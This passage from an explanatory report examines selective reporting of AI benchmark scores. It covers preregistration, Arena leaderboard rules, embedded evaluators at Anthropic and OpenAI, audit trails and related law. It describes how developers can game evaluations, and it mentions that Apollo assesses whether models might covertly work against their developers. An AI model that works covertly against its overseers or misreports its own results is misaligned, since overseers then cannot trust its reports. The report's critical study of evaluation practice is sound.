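These findings can all be true because they concern different things. Epoch checked the scores developers report for their own models on one well-known test. A company has good reason to report that score accurately, since anyone who pays for access can repeat the test within days. Far fewer people will retest the baseline in a research paper, and an abstract can emphasise the favourable results without containing any wrong numbers.

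Epoch's result is therefore least reassuring about developers' comparisons with rival models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download. Developers reran every competing model under one set-up in only 8 of the reports, and copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports in 22. Only 8 reports included any third-party evaluation.

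### Are rankings safer than scores?

If every developer inflated its scores by the same amount, the ranking would still be right. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes a more general argument for trusting rankings. He calls them the main scientific product of benchmarks because, unlike absolute scores, they carry over from one data set to another.

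His evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Popular models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

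Hardt doesn't extend this claim to today's language models, for two reasons. First, nobody outside a company knows what data its model was trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more on similar tasks. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. Second, language model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to some of these benchmarks can change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

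Selective reporting can also distort rankings, because some developers select more than others. Rankings are therefore safest for single tasks where every developer had similar opportunities to choose which results to report.

### Preregistration

Preregistration means fixing and depositing the analysis plan before seeing the results. For an AI evaluation, the plan should cover at least:

- the primary measure, such as the mean share of tasks completed over all runs
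- the model version, the settings and the number of runs
- which runs or items the evaluator will exclude, by a rule that doesn't depend on their scores
- the stopping rule, including what happens if a run crashes

A registered plan can fail to prevent selective reporting if it omits just one detail, such as when the developer will stop running the test, even if it covers everything else. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 9.5, each run has about a 15% chance of scoring 70 or more. A developer that repeats the test until it gets such a score has a 79% chance of getting one within ten runs.

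*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) looked at 92 papers that use a language model as the judge to compare systems, and only about a fifth state whether the researchers ran the evaluation more than once. In a related sample of 60 comparisons, the median improvement was 0.28 on a five-point scale, about the size of the measurement error.

*SHELF* (2026) is an AI evaluation with a preregistered decision rule. It is a synthetic benchmark for embedding models, based on bibliographic data. Its developers wanted to know whether it ranks models in the same order as two collections of real data do for classification, retrieval, clustering and pair matching.

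The researchers defined agreement before running the last three tasks. A task had to show a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with a confidence interval entirely above zero, against both real collections, and at least three of the four tasks had to meet this standard. All four tasks met it.

The developers disclose that they already knew the classification result (correlations of 0.877 and 0.777) when they wrote the rule. This made the rule easier to satisfy. If each task had an independent 50% chance of passing, the chance of at least three of four passing would be 31%, or 50% with one pass already certain. The result is still fairly convincing because every task passed.

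SHELF's developers distribute the dated plan with their own code. An outside registry would be better, since the owner of a code repository can usually alter files and dates. Even then, a developer can run the test privately, see the score and then register a plan to run it. It can also register five plans with different measures and mention only the one that worked. If each plan independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%.

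A developer can get around preregistration by running the test in secret and then registering a plan that suits the results. This is hard in medicine, because recruiting patients leaves traces, but an AI company can finish a secret trial run overnight. Preregistration is therefore much stronger if someone else holds the test questions and releases them, or runs the test, only after the developer has deposited its plan. A developer can also register several plans and report only the one with the best result, but a public list of all registrations makes this visible.

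### Leaderboard rules

Leaderboard operators can make selective reporting harder by controlling which models each developer can test. In 2025, after the dispute over private variants on Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues proposed that the operator stop developers from withdrawing scores and limit the number of private variants. The site is now called Arena, and its policy includes neither rule for unreleased models.

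Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test multiple variants before release, get the results privately, and withdraw a variant during testing. For released models, however, neither Arena nor the developer can stop a test once it begins, and Arena publishes the score at the end.

Arena did adopt other changes, including a label for the scores of models it tested before release. In its 2025 reply to the criticism, Arena planned to mark a score as provisional only if it had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. The current policy is broader and applies a "preliminary" label to every model that Arena tested anonymously before its release. However, the label now lasts until the model has "enough" new votes, and the policy doesn't give a number.

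Another change addresses the Llama 4 case. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said at the time that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customised model. Developers who want a public score before a model's general release must now confirm in writing that they will release the identical model, and promise publicly to do so within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released one.

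The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. The October version no longer mentions this option. The operator has also weakened its commitment to sharing data. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* (2025), it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, so that others could reproduce it. In the 2026 versions, it promises only "a fraction of the data" but still claims that anyone can audit the leaderboard. With a fraction of the votes, outsiders can check the method but can't fully reproduce the ranking.

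The current rules mostly address luck, which averages out as new votes come in, and developers releasing a different model from the one they tested. They don't limit how many variants a developer can test, and readers still can't see how many it tried.

A developer could easily get around a cap on private variants by paying its own panel of voters to compare fifty variants, then submitting only the winner. The cap would still help, because Arena's voters would in effect retest the winner, and the developer would have to pay for its own search.

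### Who controls an independent rerun

An outside evaluator needs to know that it is testing the right model. If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can download the same file as everyone else. A closed model runs on the company's computers, so the evaluator depends on the company to supply the right version and not change it during the test.

Even open models can perform differently depending on who hosts them. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch tested one such model, GLM-4.6, through 15 hosting services and got scores ranging from about 80% to below 40% on the same GPQA questions. The causes included truncated answers and settings that services passed on incorrectly. If an outsider's score is lower than the developer's, the host may therefore be the cause. Epoch also found that these problems tend to affect new models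 more than established ones, which matters because readers most want an independent score just after a launch.

The settings determine what a rerun can show. Common testing programs differ in their default temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. If an evaluator copies the developer's prompt and settings exactly, it can confirm that the score is reproducible, but it will also reproduce what Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call prompt hacking, the selective reporting of one favourable prompt. If it uses its own settings, it learns more about typical performance, but the developer can object that the test was unfair. An evaluator with enough money should run both tests and publish both scores.

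Permission to publish is less of a problem for tests of released models, which is one reason Epoch's comparison is valuable. Evaluators who examine unreleased models or internal records need the company's cooperation. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its staff. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

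Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

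On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which place a team of six inside the company for four months and provide for two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

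thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems closer to the pledge. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't block their publications. It can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can publicly object to them.

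Anthropic's external evaluators fall into three tiers. Those in the top two, including METR in the highest, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. If a company with this power commissions ten reviews and allows only the six most favourable to be published, readers will get a distorted picture even though all ten evaluators did honest work. The company could avoid this by publishing a list of every review it commissions, including those whose results it doesn't release.

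The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

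Embedded evaluators could in principle count a developer's variants, find its discarded runs and compare both with the published figures, but this isn't their main task. Apollo, for example, is assessing whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. An evaluator with excellent access could complete that assessment without checking whether a coding score was the best of eight runs.

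### Audit trails

The benchmark itself may also be faulty. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should include an audit trail. The trail would show how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests enforce, what its makers did to keep answers from leaking into training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a separate score for that part.

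SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, shows why a second score would help. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after finding that about 30% of the tasks in its public part were broken. By then the top score had reached 80.3%. The model with that score could have solved anywhere from about 72% of the sound tasks, if it passed every broken one, to all of them, if it passed about a third of the broken ones. OpenAI didn't publish which tasks were broken, so outsiders can't tell where in that range the model falls.

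Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing how the company built or checked the test. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that result, and the company could have had several internal tests to choose from.

The proposal deals well with faulty questions but less well with selective reporting. Most of the trail describes the benchmark, so a developer could still submit the best of 27 variants to a perfectly audited leaderboard. A leaderboard operator could also decide which tasks are "clean" after seeing which choice favours its sponsor's model. The trail would need to include the number of variants and runs, and someone independent would have to classify the tasks without seeing any model's results.

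Evaluation cards, the display system that Ghosh and colleagues built, flag a score as "first-party only" if every record of it comes from the model's developer. The flag is useful, but it could disappear without anyone rerunning the test. This would happen if another company repeated the developer's number in its own comparison table and a database recorded it as a third-party result. A database should therefore record who ran each test as well as who reported the score.

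### When selective reporting might break the law

The closest legal case is the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2025 complaint against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing. Workado settled under an order that requires it to have competent and reliable evidence for future accuracy claims.

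American law on deceptive advertising covers misleading omissions as well as false statements, if they matter to customers' decisions. A company that advertises "98% accurate" based on results from one favourable kind of text could therefore be breaking the law even if the number is real. The same reasoning could apply to a best run presented as typical, but the Workado case didn't test this. It ended in a settlement, and the alleged gap of 45 points was far larger than the few points at issue in most benchmark disputes.

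California's SB 53 is narrower. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Because the law covers misleading statements, a developer could breach it while citing a true figure. For example, it might claim that its model can't help with a biological weapon, citing the three runs that failed and omitting the seven that succeeded. An inflated office-work score would usually fall outside this rule because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

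SB 53 also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This would probably protect many analysts who made a favourable choice without noticing. No court has yet decided how to treat a safety figure that is accurate but deliberately selected.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. It proposes also requiring them to engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of their evaluations and risk reports. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists it among the transparency bills that Anthropic backed.

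Since those audits haven't started, nobody knows whether they will expose selective reporting. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own safety framework could approve a selectively reported figure if the framework allows it. Comparing the published figures with the complete run logs would give the auditor a much better chance of finding runs the company left out.
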